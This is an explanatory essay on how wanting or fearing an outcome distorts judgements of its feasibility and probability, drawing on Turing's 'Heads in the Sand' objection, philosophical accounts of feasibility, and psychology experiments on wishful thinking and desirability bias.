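# How desire and fear bear on judgements of what is feasible

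## What is the difference between wanting an outcome and judging it feasible?

An outcome is feasible if people could bring it about by trying, and desirable if it would be good to have. These are separate questions, since a cure for every cancer would be just as desirable if it were impossible. Still, people often judge whether an outcome can happen by how wonderful or terrible it would be. Psychologists have studied this tendency as a bias, philosophers have argued over whether it is ever legitimate, and people show it in disputes about what artificial intelligence will be able to do.

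An early example of fear influencing a judgement of feasibility appears in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950). Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He asked whether there are imaginable digital computers that would do well at this game. He thought there were, and he considered nine objections. One, which he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, was that the consequences of machines thinking "would be too dreadful", so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so".

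Turing thought that people seldom state this argument so openly, but that it affects most of those who consider the matter at all. He wrote that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer that superiority to be necessary, because then humans could not lose it. He expected the feeling to be strong among intellectuals, who value the power of thinking more than others do. He did not find the argument "sufficiently substantial to require refutation" and suggested consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

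That is more a joke than an argument, and it doesn't explain what is wrong with the objection. The objection uses two verbs, "hope" and "believe". Someone who dreads the prospect of thinking machines can sensibly hope that machines cannot think, but needs some further reason to believe it, because the belief could be false however strong the dread is.

### Desirable, feasible and probable

Political philosophers have worked hardest on defining "feasible", mostly because they often criticise each other's theories as infeasible. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012) start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They turn this into two tests, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*. The yes-or-no test rules out only what conflicts with a hard constraint, a limit that nobody can breach, such as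 a law of logic or physics. Under the comparative test, one outcome is more feasible than another if success is more probable given that the agent tries. This test also takes account of soft constraints, which are economic, institutional and cultural facts that make success less likely without ruling it out.

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes the graded version as a conditional probability:

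feasibility of O = P(O | the best available action)

The feasibility of an outcome is the chance that it would happen if someone took whichever available action gives it the best chance. For example, whether a person can break a window depends on what would happen if they threw a brick at it, not if they stared at it.

Her main example is a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. A fruit-pickers' union is nearby and has no other work. To use invented numbers, the union would have a 0.95 chance of getting all the grapes in if it took the job, so the harvest is highly feasible. But suppose the members dislike the owner, there is only a 0.1 chance that they will agree to work, and nobody else will do it. The probability that the grapes come in is then only 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.095, even though the harvest is still highly feasible. If a single eager picker took the union's place, she would certainly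 try, but she could not finish in time however hard she worked.

Lawford-Smith deliberately excludes an agent's own reluctance when judging what is feasible for her. A person may be able to do something she is unwilling to do, and treating unwillingness as inability would let people escape obligations just by being unwilling. Other people's reluctance does count. The vineyard's owner can offer wages but can't pick the crop alone, so the pickers' dislike of him is one of his obstacles. Whether their reluctance counts therefore depends on whether the judgement is about what is feasible for him or for them.

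The weak spot is the notion of trying. Lawford-Smith accepts that extreme addiction, compulsion or phobia can make a person unable to act, while milder forms may amount to little more than not trying, and it is hard to say where one becomes the other. Hamlin thinks the notion needs much more work. Some critics go further and object that an account which assumes people try leaves out whatever stops them from trying. This seems a fair complaint about hard cases, but there is still a difference between "would succeed if tried" and "will happen", as the vineyard example shows.

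Dror (1969) uses the word differently. *The Prediction of Political Feasibility* defines political feasibility partly as a probability distribution over policy options, and lists the main actors' intentions among the things that shape it. By that definition, the union's reluctance makes the harvest less feasible. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the harvest and still disagree about whether it is "feasible". From here on, "feasible" means that the outcome would happen if the relevant people tried, and "probable" means that it is likely to happen, given how likely they are to try.

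Turing made both a feasibility claim and a forecast. He claimed that some imaginable computer would do well at his game, and he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. The forecast failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts that the programs entered for the Loebner Prize, an annual competition built around the game, were nowhere near that standard at the end of the century. But when something happens later than forecast, the delay is no evidence that it is impossible, and Turing's feasibility claim has held up much better.

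A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was the first to find that people judged language models to be human as often as they did actual humans, according to the UC San Diego news item *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a Turing test in Finnish, a language with relatively little training data, and predicted that the judges would identify the model. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which is about what guessing would give. The sample is small, other implementations have had different results, and passing the test doesn't settle whether a machine thinks, though it does bear on the question Turing asked instead. The result did not depend on how dreadful thinking machines would be.

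### Credence, evidence and expected value

A credence is a person's degree of confidence that something is true, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Evidence for a claim is anything that is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a householder's cellar has a 0.02 chance of flooding this year. A flood would ruin all the furniture she keeps there, which is worth 1,000 pounds, so her expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 pounds. Then she inherits some paintings and stores them there too, so a flood would now cost her 10,000 pounds in total. Her expected loss rises to 200 pounds, but the probability of a flood is still 0.02, because the paintings don't affect whether the cellar floods.

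What she should do has changed, however. A barrier that costs 150 pounds and reliably keeps the water out was a poor buy when the expected loss was 20 pounds, but it is a good one now, assuming she cares only about the average cost in money. Someone who tells her that her flood risk has gone up tenfold is right if they mean the expected loss, but the chance of a flood hasn't changed. "Risk" can mean either, which is one reason people confuse the two.

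Evidence works on the other input. A credence of 0.02 is the same as odds of 1 to 49. Suppose she learns that there is heavy snow in the hills upstream, and that such snow is four times as common in years with a flood as in years without one. The rule for updating is to multiply the odds by that ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | flood) / P(evidence | no flood)

This gives odds of 4 to 49, or a credence of about 0.075, and raises the expected loss on the full cellar to about 755 pounds. When the same rule is applied to the value of the paintings, the ratio is 1, because they are worth exactly as much in years when the river floods as in years when it doesn't. The odds therefore stay at 1 to 49. The stakes can affect the chance of a flood if they lead somebody to act, as when a town builds a levee because it has so much to lose. But they do so only through the levee, and one has to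 check that the town really built it.

In Lawford-Smith's similar account of political decisions, people weigh the probabilities of outcomes against how desirable they are and how risky the actions are. Feasibility is "independent of both desirability and risk". So an outcome with low feasibility can be worth pursuing if it would be good enough, but an outcome with no feasibility never is.

### Four inferences from value to feasibility

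Some inferences confuse wanting an outcome with judging it feasible. For example, someone might conclude that researchers will eradicate a disease because doing so would spare millions of people. Psychologists call this desirability bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. Hamlin uses the eradication of a disease as an example of something surely desirable that may or may not be feasible. He adds that where no vaccine exists but a discovery seems possible, wanting one can help to set research priorities. That gives researchers a reason to look for a vaccine without showing that they can find one.

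Turing's objectors feared an outcome and concluded that it was impossible, and judges can do the same. In 1980 the English judge Lord Denning ruled against six men, imprisoned for the Birmingham pub bombings, who were suing the police over beatings in custody. He reasoned that if the men won, it would mean that the police had committed perjury and used violence and threats, and that this was "such an appalling vista" that the case should go no further. Strictly, his conclusion was about the lawsuit, but it looks reasonable only to someone who has already ruled out that the police had done these things. The Court of Appeal quashed the men's convictions in 1991.

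Fear can also make an outcome seem more likely. A nervous passenger imagines the plane going down, finds the thought unbearable, and comes to think a crash quite probable. Someone might reason the same way about machines that enslave or exterminate humanity. In the "Heads in the Sand" objection, the same dread leads to the opposite conclusion, that this can't happen. The two conclusions can't both be right, and the dread itself gives no reason to prefer either.

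The last inference goes from "must be prevented" to "preventable". For example, someone might reason that because rising seas threaten to submerge low-lying countries and the world cannot let that happen, there must be a way to stop it. They are judging whether prevention is feasible, not whether the feared outcome is, so they can think disaster is likely on the present course and still believe, without evidence, that a remedy exists. The inference seems somewhat more respectable because of the principle that "ought implies can", which means that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do.

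### The argument from consequences

Logicians call the general pattern an argument from consequences. It infers that a claim is true or false from how good or bad things would be if it were true or if people believed it. The negative form is: if P, then Q; Q would be terrible; therefore P is false. This resembles a valid argument: if P, then Q; Q is false; therefore P is false. But it replaces "Q is false" with "Q would be terrible", and Q can be both terrible and true.

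Fear of an outcome can be a reason not to pursue it, even though it isn't evidence that the outcome is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the "Heads in the Sand" worries about thinking machines as expressions of fear, not as an argument that machines can't think. The entry leaves open whether the fears are sound. But someone who took them seriously, and who already believed that people could build thinking machines, might see in them a reason to give up the project. Dread is a reason against building such machines only if the attempt might succeed, since nobody needs a reason to refrain from the impossible. A person whose dread persuades him that thinking machines are impossible can therefore no longer use that dread as a reason not to build them.

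Confidence that an outcome is feasible may comfort a patient or keep a team working. Philosophers disagree about whether such benefits can be a reason to hold a belief. Evidentialists say they cannot, because they accept only evidence as a reason. But even someone who thinks benefits can be a reason can grant that the comfort does not make the belief more likely to be true.

### What caused a belief and what supports it

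It would also be a mistake to reject the "Heads in the Sand" objection just because fear lies behind it. We can't learn from the cause of a belief whether evidence and argument support it. A man who denies that machines can think because the idea frightens him may also have a good argument, and that argument still needs an answer.

Turing thought that the theological objection, on which God gives immortal souls to humans and not to machines, owed its popularity to a wish for human superiority. He still answered it in theological terms, arguing that it seemed to limit God's omnipotence, since God could presumably give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit. He gave a different explanation for why people insist that a machine will never be kind, fall in love, or do anything really new. He thought they had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each good for one narrow purpose, and had concluded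 that machines must be like that. Unlike a wish, this experience is evidence for the belief it causes, but Turing criticised it as weak evidence because most of the machines they had seen had very small storage capacity.

The mathematical objection rests on proofs, one of them Turing's own, that any given digital computer must fail on certain questions. Turing admitted that catching a machine in such a failure gives people a feeling of superiority, and perhaps some of them liked the theorems for that reason. But the theorems are true regardless, so he replied that the objection also assumes, without proof, that the human intellect is free of the same limits.

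## Does wanting an outcome make people judge it more likely?

In the American presidential election of 1932, 93 per cent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, while 73 per cent of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. In a study of more than 1,000 soccer fans, 93 per cent expected their favourite team to win. The psychologists Krizan and Windschitl (2007) report these and similar figures in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, but they don't count them as evidence of desirability bias, or wishful thinking, because preference and expectation can go together for other reasons.

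### Why a correlation is not enough

Wanting Roosevelt to win may have raised his supporters' estimate of his chances. But some voters may have come to prefer him because they expected him to win, which researchers call a bandwagon effect. Others may have learned something that affected both their preference and their expectation. Hearing that Roosevelt was a gifted campaigner, for example, would have given a voter reason to like him and to expect him to win. This is hard to rule out statistically because, as Krizan and Windschitl (2009) explain in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, a researcher would have to account for what each voter had learned as well as how much. Two voters may know the same number of facts about a candidate, but one may have read that he is thoughtful and the other that he is impetuous.

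Overoptimism, like a correlation between desire and expectation, does not prove that wanting an outcome makes people judge it more likely, because people can make the same mistakes with nothing at stake. A man may underestimate his risk of a disease because nobody has told him what causes it, and a roulette player may expect red because black has come up five times in a row.

Researchers can avoid these problems by assigning preferences at random. If a coin flip decides who will profit from an outcome, the people who want it and the people who don't will have much the same knowledge and temperament on average. Any reliable difference in their expectations must then come from something the coin flip changed. Researchers also pick outcomes that participants can't influence, because a runner who badly wants to win may train harder, and would then be right to think her chances had gone up. The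 experiments therefore measure judgements of probability and provide only indirect evidence about judgements of feasibility, since people predicting a match, for example, already accept that either team could win.

### The marked-card experiments

The classic design comes from Marks, who used it with children in 1951, and Irwin, who repeated it with undergraduates in 1953. As Krizan and Windschitl describe it, the experimenter shows the participant several packs of cards. For each pack, the experimenter states what proportion of the cards have a picture or other mark, from one in ten to nine in ten, and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose a point. The participant then says whether he or she expects to draw a marked card. Marks asked the children for "what you really believe will happen". Each proportion comes up once with a point to win and once with a point to lose, so only the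 stakes differ.

Across all the proportions of marked cards, 61 per cent of Irwin's students expected to draw one when it would win them a point, and 48 per cent when it would lose them one. The gap was far larger among the children. When only one card in ten had a picture, almost half of them expected to draw one if it meant a gain, and none did if it meant a loss.

Irwin's result is hard to explain by a bandwagon effect or background knowledge. But the experimenter knew the stakes and asked the questions aloud, and may have given the answer away by tone of voice. Rotter objected in 1954 that the points might change only what people say they expect, since they had no particular need to separate their expectations from their wishes. When half the cards are marked, "marked" is as good an answer as "unmarked", so a student who always names the card he wants hasn't made a mistake and may still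 judge its probability to be exactly one half.

### Looking for the effect in probabilities

A more direct test is to ask people to estimate the probability. *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1993) reports seven experiments, most of which found no wishful thinking. In four of them, participants looked at a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the chance of drawing one of the colours at random. They gave no higher estimates when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In two of these four experiments, estimates tended to be lower when the colour would win them money.

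A jar of beads may leave too little room for imagination, so Bar-Hillel and Budescu wrote short stories about two rivals, such as firms competing for a contract. They added details that made one rival more attractive without affecting its chances, such as asking participants to imagine that they owned stock in one of the firms. This did not change the probabilities participants gave, though Krizan and Windschitl object that people have little reason to care about imaginary stock. When the experimenters offered a real ticket for a 75-dollar lottery if a particular rival won, participants did rate that rival's chances slightly higher. In the last experiment, participants estimated the chance that the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week. Some would get a lottery ticket if it did and others if it didn't, but the two groups' estimates did not differ. However, there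 was also a 20-dollar prize for the most accurate participant, and some participants' comments suggested that this had stopped their wishes from influencing their estimates.

Sports fans are notorious for wishful thinking, so the soccer World Cup should be a better place to look for desirability bias. In an experiment published in 2008, participants estimated teams' chances in upcoming World Cup games. The experimenters promised each participant money if a randomly chosen team won. Participants gave a team a higher probability of winning if they stood to gain from its victory than if they stood to gain from its opponent's. This may not have been desirability bias, though, because in a follow-up with no money involved, participants also judged a team more likely to win when the experimenters merely made it salient.

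A prize gives people a reason both to want a team to win and to think about that team, and random assignment can't separate the two. Given the follow-up, attention alone could explain the result in the version with money, though desire may also have had an effect. One way to tell them apart is to draw attention to an unwelcome outcome, as in the experiments with threatened harm in the next section.

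### Predictions and probabilities in the 2007 meta-analysis

Krizan and Windschitl searched for every experiment, published or not, that varied how desirable an outcome was and asked people what they expected. They found only 17 reports. They pooled the results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which larger studies count for more, and analysed yes-or-no predictions separately from judgements of likelihood.

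For predictions they used an odds ratio, which compares the odds that people predict an outcome when they want it with the odds when they don't. With Irwin's figures, this is:

odds ratio = (61/39) / (48/52) ≈ 1.7

A ratio of 1 would mean that desire made no difference. The measure for likelihood judgements was Hedges' g, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. A g of 0 means no difference, and researchers usually call 0.2 small.

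| Type of event | What people gave | Samples | Participants | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Yes-or-no prediction | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 (1.89 to 2.71) |
| Games of chance | Probability or confidence | 9 | 286 | g = 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) |
| Contests and other realistic events | Probability | 5 | 409 | g = 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |

An odds ratio of 2.26 means that if 40 per cent of people would predict a card they didn't want, about 60 per cent would predict it if they did. When Krizan and Windschitl converted the likelihood judgements about games of chance to the same scale, the ratio was 1.01. So wanting a card made people much more willing to predict it but hardly changed the probability they gave it.

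The average effect in this group was almost zero, but the nine effects varied a good deal. In one experiment, researchers made half of the participants hungry and let everyone try to win a hamburger by picking the winning card out of ten. The hungry participants were more confident of picking it. About half of the nine effects, however, pointed towards pessimism.

The small effect for realistic events matters most for everyday judgement, but it is also the least certain. In two experiments on darts, people rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the opposing team's members did, although the experimenter had only just put the teams together. In a dot-estimating competition, people favoured the contestant whose victory would earn them 15 dollars, but only if they had already seen that contestant win a trial. They seem to have needed a little evidence to support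 their optimism. In a trivia contest, people were too optimistic about their teammate in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones, with no overall bias in the teammate's favour.

The pooling method assumes that all the studies measure one underlying effect, which is doubtful for such a mixed collection. Krizan and Windschitl also had to leave out two experiments that had found no significant effect, because the published reports gave too few figures. With those included, the average would probably have been below 0.20. They found no experiment that asked for yes-or-no predictions about realistic events, so nobody could separate the effect of asking for predictions from the effect of using games of chance.

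### Guessing in the hopeful direction

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, tried to explain why the card experiments work so reliably. The experimenters might have been giving cues. Desire might distort how people see the evidence, so that "4 out of 10" seems like more when they want the card. Or people might see the evidence correctly but require less of it before they predict something they want. Windschitl and colleagues favoured a fourth explanation, biased guessing, in which people are mostly realistic about the evidence but guess in the direction they hope for when a prediction feels arbitrary to them.

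A computer showed the stakes to the participant but not to the experimenter, to keep the experimenter from giving cues. Fifteen students each made predictions about 30 decks of ten cards. Every card had one of two marks, and drawing the critical mark would win the student a dollar, cost the student a dollar or do nothing. Each correct prediction also earned 25 cents. The students predicted the critical mark 68.7 per cent of the time when it would win them a dollar, 50 per cent when it was neutral, and 38 per cent when it would cost them a dollar.

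These figures are also hard to explain by attention alone. A card that will lose someone a dollar is surely at least as noticeable as one that neither wins nor loses them money, yet the students predicted the losing card less often. Whatever explains the World Cup result, people's predictions about cards seem to be influenced by what they want.

The bias was largest when five of the ten cards had the critical mark. Both marks were then equally likely, so a hopeful guess cost nothing on average. With four critical cards, predicting the critical mark lowers the chance of being right from 60 to 40 per cent, which at 25 cents a prediction costs an average of 5 cents. A student might think that loss small enough to accept in order to predict the card he wants.

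In the next experiment, another 15 students did the card task and 39 answered trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. Again they stood to win or lose a dollar depending on which answer was true, whatever they predicted. The gap between wanted and unwanted outcomes was 26 percentage points for the cards but only 5.6 for the trivia, too small to be statistically reliable. If desire distorted how people see evidence, the gap should have been at least as large for trivia, because half-remembered facts are easier to distort than a stated number of cards. Someone who leans even slightly towards the whale would have to go against her own belief to answer "lion".

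The bias returned when people had no basis for choosing an answer. Windschitl and colleagues asked 30 students a set of questions that included 12 almost impossible ones, such as whether Paris established the first police force in 1676 or 1667. On those 12, students chose the critical answer 48.3 per cent of the time when they wanted it to be true and 30.8 per cent when they wanted it to be false. This fits biased guessing well, though the bias was not significantly larger on the impossible questions than on the ordinary ones.

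They then had 46 students judge likelihood in the card task. Some chose between the two marks, and others moved a slider between "definitely" one and "definitely" the other. The gap between wanted and unwanted cards was almost 35 points for the choice. For the slider it was 5 points (52.8 against 47.8), just short of significance. Finally, 44 students rated each card on two sliders, one for their statistical assessment and one for their hunch. Their hunches were higher for the cards they wanted, but their assessments were not.

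The samples are small and include only American undergraduates. Still, the experiments give a fairly specific answer to Rotter's 1954 complaint. He was right that much of the effect lies in what people are willing to predict. But people may predict hopefully because they think a prediction can be based on a hunch, not because they are hiding anything.

### Two ways of asking who will win

Logically, "Which team will win?" and "Which team is more likely to win?" call for the same answer. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues tested whether people treat them as the same question, using real sporting contests for which nobody supplied the odds.

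In one experiment, 269 students watched about six minutes of a women's college basketball game. A coin flip assigned each student to the red or white team, and students would get a candy bar if their team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but trailed by one point. Among students who made a prediction, 75.4 per cent said their own team would win. Among those who judged which team was more likely to win, 48.9 per cent chose their own, about what we would expect if the candy bar had no effect.

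Most of the difference came from students on the white side, who wanted the team in the slightly worse position to win. In the prediction group, 74.1 per cent of them said white would win, but in the likelihood group only 31.1 per cent said white was more likely to win. For students on the red side, the evidence favoured the team they wanted to win, and the wording hardly affected their answers.

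Park and colleagues repeated this with an obstacle race between two athletes, Hobie Call, who led throughout, and Cody Moat, who was close behind. Participants would do a pleasant task afterwards, such as rating animal memes, if their athlete won, and write about an experience of losing if he lost. The analysis covered 314 students. Of those who wanted Cody to win, 82.3 per cent predicted that he would, but only 44.2 per cent of a comparable group said he was the more likely winner.

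That 44.2 per cent is still well above the 15.3 per cent of Hobie's supporters who thought Cody more likely to win. So desire did shift judgements of likelihood about the race, though much less than it shifted predictions. It hadn't shifted judgements of likelihood about the basketball game at all.

These results forced a change to the biased-guessing account. Windschitl and colleagues had thought that likelihood judgements resist desire because a sliding scale leaves no room for an arbitrary guess. But here both questions offered only two answers, and in the race, likelihood judgements were much the same on a six-point scale as with two options. Park and colleagues suggest that the wording matters because people take a request for a prediction as an invitation to give a hunch. The 101 people they asked to rate the two questions did see the prediction question as more of a request for a hunch,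 though the difference was modest.

People can also be inconsistent in this way outside the laboratory. Park and colleagues cite a study of petroleum exploration in which many industry experts predicted that a well would succeed even though they had put its chance of success below 30 per cent. Anyone reading a survey, including those about what people expect from AI, should therefore check whether it asked what will happen or how likely it is.

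### Fans with real allegiances

People want a victory for a team they have followed since childhood much more than they want a candy bar, so field studies of fans can examine stronger desires, but they lack random assignment. *Not by desire alone* (Russo and Corbin, 2016) cites Massey, Simmons and Armor's study of American football fans among the evidence that the bias persists even when people are offered as much as 50 dollars for accuracy. This makes it less plausible that fans forecast a win only to show support, since doing so could cost them the reward. But fans choose their teams, and they read and hear different things about them, so the football evidence can't show that desire alone is responsible.

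Russo and Corbin's own experiment had the same limitation. In August and September 2014, 708 baseball fans predicted the winners of eight games, one of which involved their favourite team, and gave their confidence in each prediction. Russo and Corbin used the average forecast of four statistical models as an impartial standard. Fans who received no special treatment put their own team's chances about 15 percentage points above that average, and fans who cared more about the game tended to overestimate by more.

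The 15 points are not all due to desire, as one game between the New York Yankees and the Texas Rangers shows. Yankees fans rated their team's chances about 24 points higher than the models did, but Rangers fans rated theirs about 8 points lower, so both groups overrated the Yankees by the models' standard. The gap of about 16 points between the two groups is a better measure of the effect of allegiance. If allegiance affected both groups equally, it shifted each group's estimate by about 8 points. These numbers are rough because the comparison included only 7 Rangers fans. Russo and Corbin corrected for errors shared by both teams' fans with a measure that compared fans within each game, and their main results remained.

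They wanted to know whether part of the bias comes from a wish to keep one's beliefs consistent. To strengthen that wish, they gave some participants a puzzle in which they had three minutes to explain conflicting facts, and then an unrelated article to read. A comparison group got an easier version of the puzzle. Among fans who had done the hard puzzle, the bias rose to 18.6 points when they said which team they wanted to win before predicting the winner, and fell to 6.2 when they made the prediction first.

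The likely reason is that people make each answer consistent with whatever they are thinking about at the time. Fans who start with their preference fit the prediction to it, and fans who start with the prediction fit it to the facts about the game. Asking for the prediction first is a limited remedy for wishful thinking, because the order of the questions had no effect on the bias without the hard puzzle. We also don't know how often people in ordinary life are in the state of mind that the puzzle produced.

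### When the effect is strong, weak or absent

The effect of desire on predictions depends greatly on how evenly the evidence is balanced. In Krizan and Windschitl's meta-analysis, the odds ratio for predictions was 4.26 when half the cards had marks and 2.55 when only one in ten did, though the variation across proportions was not statistically significant. The pattern is clearer in the toy-car race experiments that Windschitl, Miller and colleagues report in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*. Fifty-three students each received a blue or yellow team of cars at random and could win a snack if their team did well. They examined each pair of cars before predicting the winner.

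When the two cars looked equally fast, students on the yellow team predicted a yellow win 74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for students on the blue team. When the blue car looked faster, the figures were 9.8 and 2 per cent. When the yellow car looked faster, they were 85.3 and 82.5 per cent, not a reliable difference. So even students who strongly wanted their own car to win hardly ever predicted that it would when it was obviously slower.

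Windschitl and colleagues had also expected more bias on a track full of bumps and posts, where luck matters more and a hopeful guess is easier to excuse, but they didn't find it. In a follow-up with 72 students, they added so many obstacles that the slower car won about a third of the unequal races, and the bias was still no larger than on a less cluttered track. A different task they tried later showed some sign of such an effect, but not in the overall results. These findings count against the part of the biased-guessing account that says randomness makes people feel free to guess. The experimenters in the car races followed a script, but they knew which team each student wanted, so the worry about unintended cues applies here too.

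Paying people to be accurate has not clearly reduced the bias. Among the card experiments in the meta-analysis, the odds ratio was 2.31 without an incentive and 2.09 with one, a difference well within chance, but the incentives were mostly small and there were few studies to compare. The bias also does not seem to depend on a feeling of control. In most of the relevant experiments, people who picked their own card were no more biased than people whose card the experimenter picked.

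The expectation of being proved wrong may matter more. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that forecasts are less open to wishful thinking than opinions about one's own character or the quality of an argument, because forecasters know that the outcome will show whether they were right. People also tend to become more critical as an event gets closer, and some lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. Nearly all of the outcomes in these experiments were settled within minutes or days. A prediction that researchers will be able to cure a disease within fifty years may not be settled for decades, and the evidence for and against it is often evenly balanced. On Krizan and Windschitl's reasoning, desire should influence that kind of judgement more, but experimenters can't wait that long to find out whether the prediction was right.

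## Does fearing an outcome make people judge it more likely, or less?

Experiments have found both effects. When one of two patterns on a screen may bring an electric shock, people get worse at recognising that pattern, as though they would rather not see it. But people have also judged a very harmful event more likely than a fairly neutral one, even though they could see the odds.

Someone who fears an outcome also wants it not to happen, so desirability bias alone would always make feared outcomes seem less likely. It therefore can't explain why a nervous air passenger comes to expect a crash. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, some of which have held up much better than others in later tests.

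### Threatened shocks and losses

The best evidence that fear can make an outcome seem less likely comes from *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024). Its five experiments, with 1,714 participants, tested whether people deceive themselves about a threat to feel less anxious while they wait for it.

In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam wore a shock device on one wrist. A striped patch flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and they had to say whether it leaned left or right. Patches leaning one way brought a one-in-three chance of a shock within eight seconds, and patches leaning the other way brought none. The dangerous direction varied, and participants knew which it was. Each participant had set the shock beforehand to a strength they rated between 7 and 9 out of 10 for pain.

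The answers had no effect on the shock, and accurate answers could win money, so participants did best by answering as accurately as they could. They identified 72.3 per cent of the safe patches correctly and 68.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. Engelmann and colleagues interpret this gap as wishful thinking.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, under a payment rule that rewarded honest ratings. The effect on these ratings was about as large. On average, participants gave a probability of 48.6 per cent to having seen the dangerous patch, when the true figure was 50. The shift was small, but the threat affected probabilities as well as answers, unlike the stakes in the card experiments.

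The next three experiments took place online, and the threat was losing money that the experimenters had given participants. Accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower for threatening patterns than for harmless ones when participants judged a single striped patch. The difference was about 4 points when they had to draw a conclusion from eight patches in a row, and 8.5 points when they had to say whether most of 100 dots were blue or red. Across all participants in the four experiments, average accuracy was 78.1 per cent for harmless patterns and 69.8 per cent for threatening ones. The effect varied so much from task to task that we can't use these figures to predict its size elsewhere.

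In all four experiments, the effect was stronger when the pattern was harder to make out. With shocks, the gap was about 8 points for the hardest patches and only 2 or 3 points for the others, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Similarly, in the toy-car races, students' wishes affected their predictions most when the two cars looked equally fast.

Carelessness caused by fear doesn't seem to explain the results. If it did, people should have been most accurate when there was no threat at all, but when they had no money to lose, they were less accurate than on the harmless patterns and more accurate than on the threatening ones. The threat should also have reduced accuracy most on the easy patterns, where people could be surest that they were in danger, but it reduced accuracy least there. Some participants may have believed, despite the instructions, that their answers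 affected their losses, but this doesn't seem to explain the results either. The 81 per cent who later answered a question about this correctly showed a gap of 8.3 points, not reliably different from the 9.7 points among the rest.

The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. Half of its 600 participants started with 16 pounds and lost 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared. The others started with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with 8 pounds, so they differed only in how the experimenters described the money. Participants facing losses were about 14 points less accurate on the pattern that cost them money. The effect was reversed for those hoping for gains, who were about 5 points more accurate on the pattern that brought them nothing.

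The pessimism about gains may have been a kind of insurance. A participant who says she didn't see the winning pattern may still collect the accuracy prize if she is right. People who described themselves as risk-seeking, who should care less about insurance, showed little of this pessimism.

Engelmann and colleagues think that earlier laboratory studies found little wishful thinking because nearly all of them dealt with gains. This may partly explain why the 2007 meta-analysis found so little effect on probabilities in games of chance. It can't be the whole explanation, because some of the card experiments also threatened students with losing a dollar, and their probability judgements still hardly moved. A patch that appears for 150 milliseconds is easier to misjudge than the proportion of marked cards when students have been told it is four in ten, so the ambiguity of the evidence may matter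 as much as the fear.

### What larger threats and larger prizes changed

Engelmann and colleagues had started from a model in which people trade the comfort of a false belief against its cost. In the model, the amount of wishful thinking is:

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how prone the person is to anxiety, q is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, and Z is how unpleasant the shock would be. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is the mental effort of believing something against the evidence, which is greater when the evidence is clear. A worse threat should therefore increase wishful thinking, and a larger prize should reduce it.

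The results gave little support to either prediction. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to 5 pounds made people more anxious, from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but widened the gap by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Raising the prize for a correct answer from 10 pence to 8 pounds left the gap at about 17 percentage points. People took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, so they had noticed the larger prize. With 8 pounds at stake, they identified 60.3 per cent of the threatening patterns, against 71.2 per cent when no loss was possible, so the threat cost them an average of 0.109 × 8 = 0.87 pounds.

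People had more scope to improve with the dots, because they had up to 40 seconds and could count them. Among those who said they sometimes counted, a larger prize did reduce the gap. Those who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those who never did, and showed no reliable wishful thinking. But they chose to count, so they may have been less inclined to fool themselves anyway. Still, the results fit the revised model that Engelmann and colleagues propose, in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the evidence, but not beyond it. On this view, paying people to be right helps only if it leads them to get better evidence.

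People also differed a good deal. Most leaned towards the reassuring answer, but some leaned the other way, and a person's bias in half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half. People who say they usually expect the worst may have shown less wishful thinking, but the link was clear only after Engelmann and colleagues excluded participants who had found the instructions difficult.

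### When people fear the remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, suggest that American Republicans are more sceptical than Democrats about climate science partly because many Republicans dislike the remedies that people discuss most, which makes them less willing to believe in the problem. Campbell said in Duke University's announcement, *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

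Three of their four studies concerned the environment. In one experiment they asked people whether they agreed that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. According to The College Fix, in *Shocking study: Conservatives don't reject climate change*, 55 per cent of Republicans agreed when the emphasis was on free-market solutions, compared with 22 per cent when it was on government regulation. Policy partly determines how much the planet warms this century, but that gives Republicans no obvious reason to expect more warming under the remedy they prefer.

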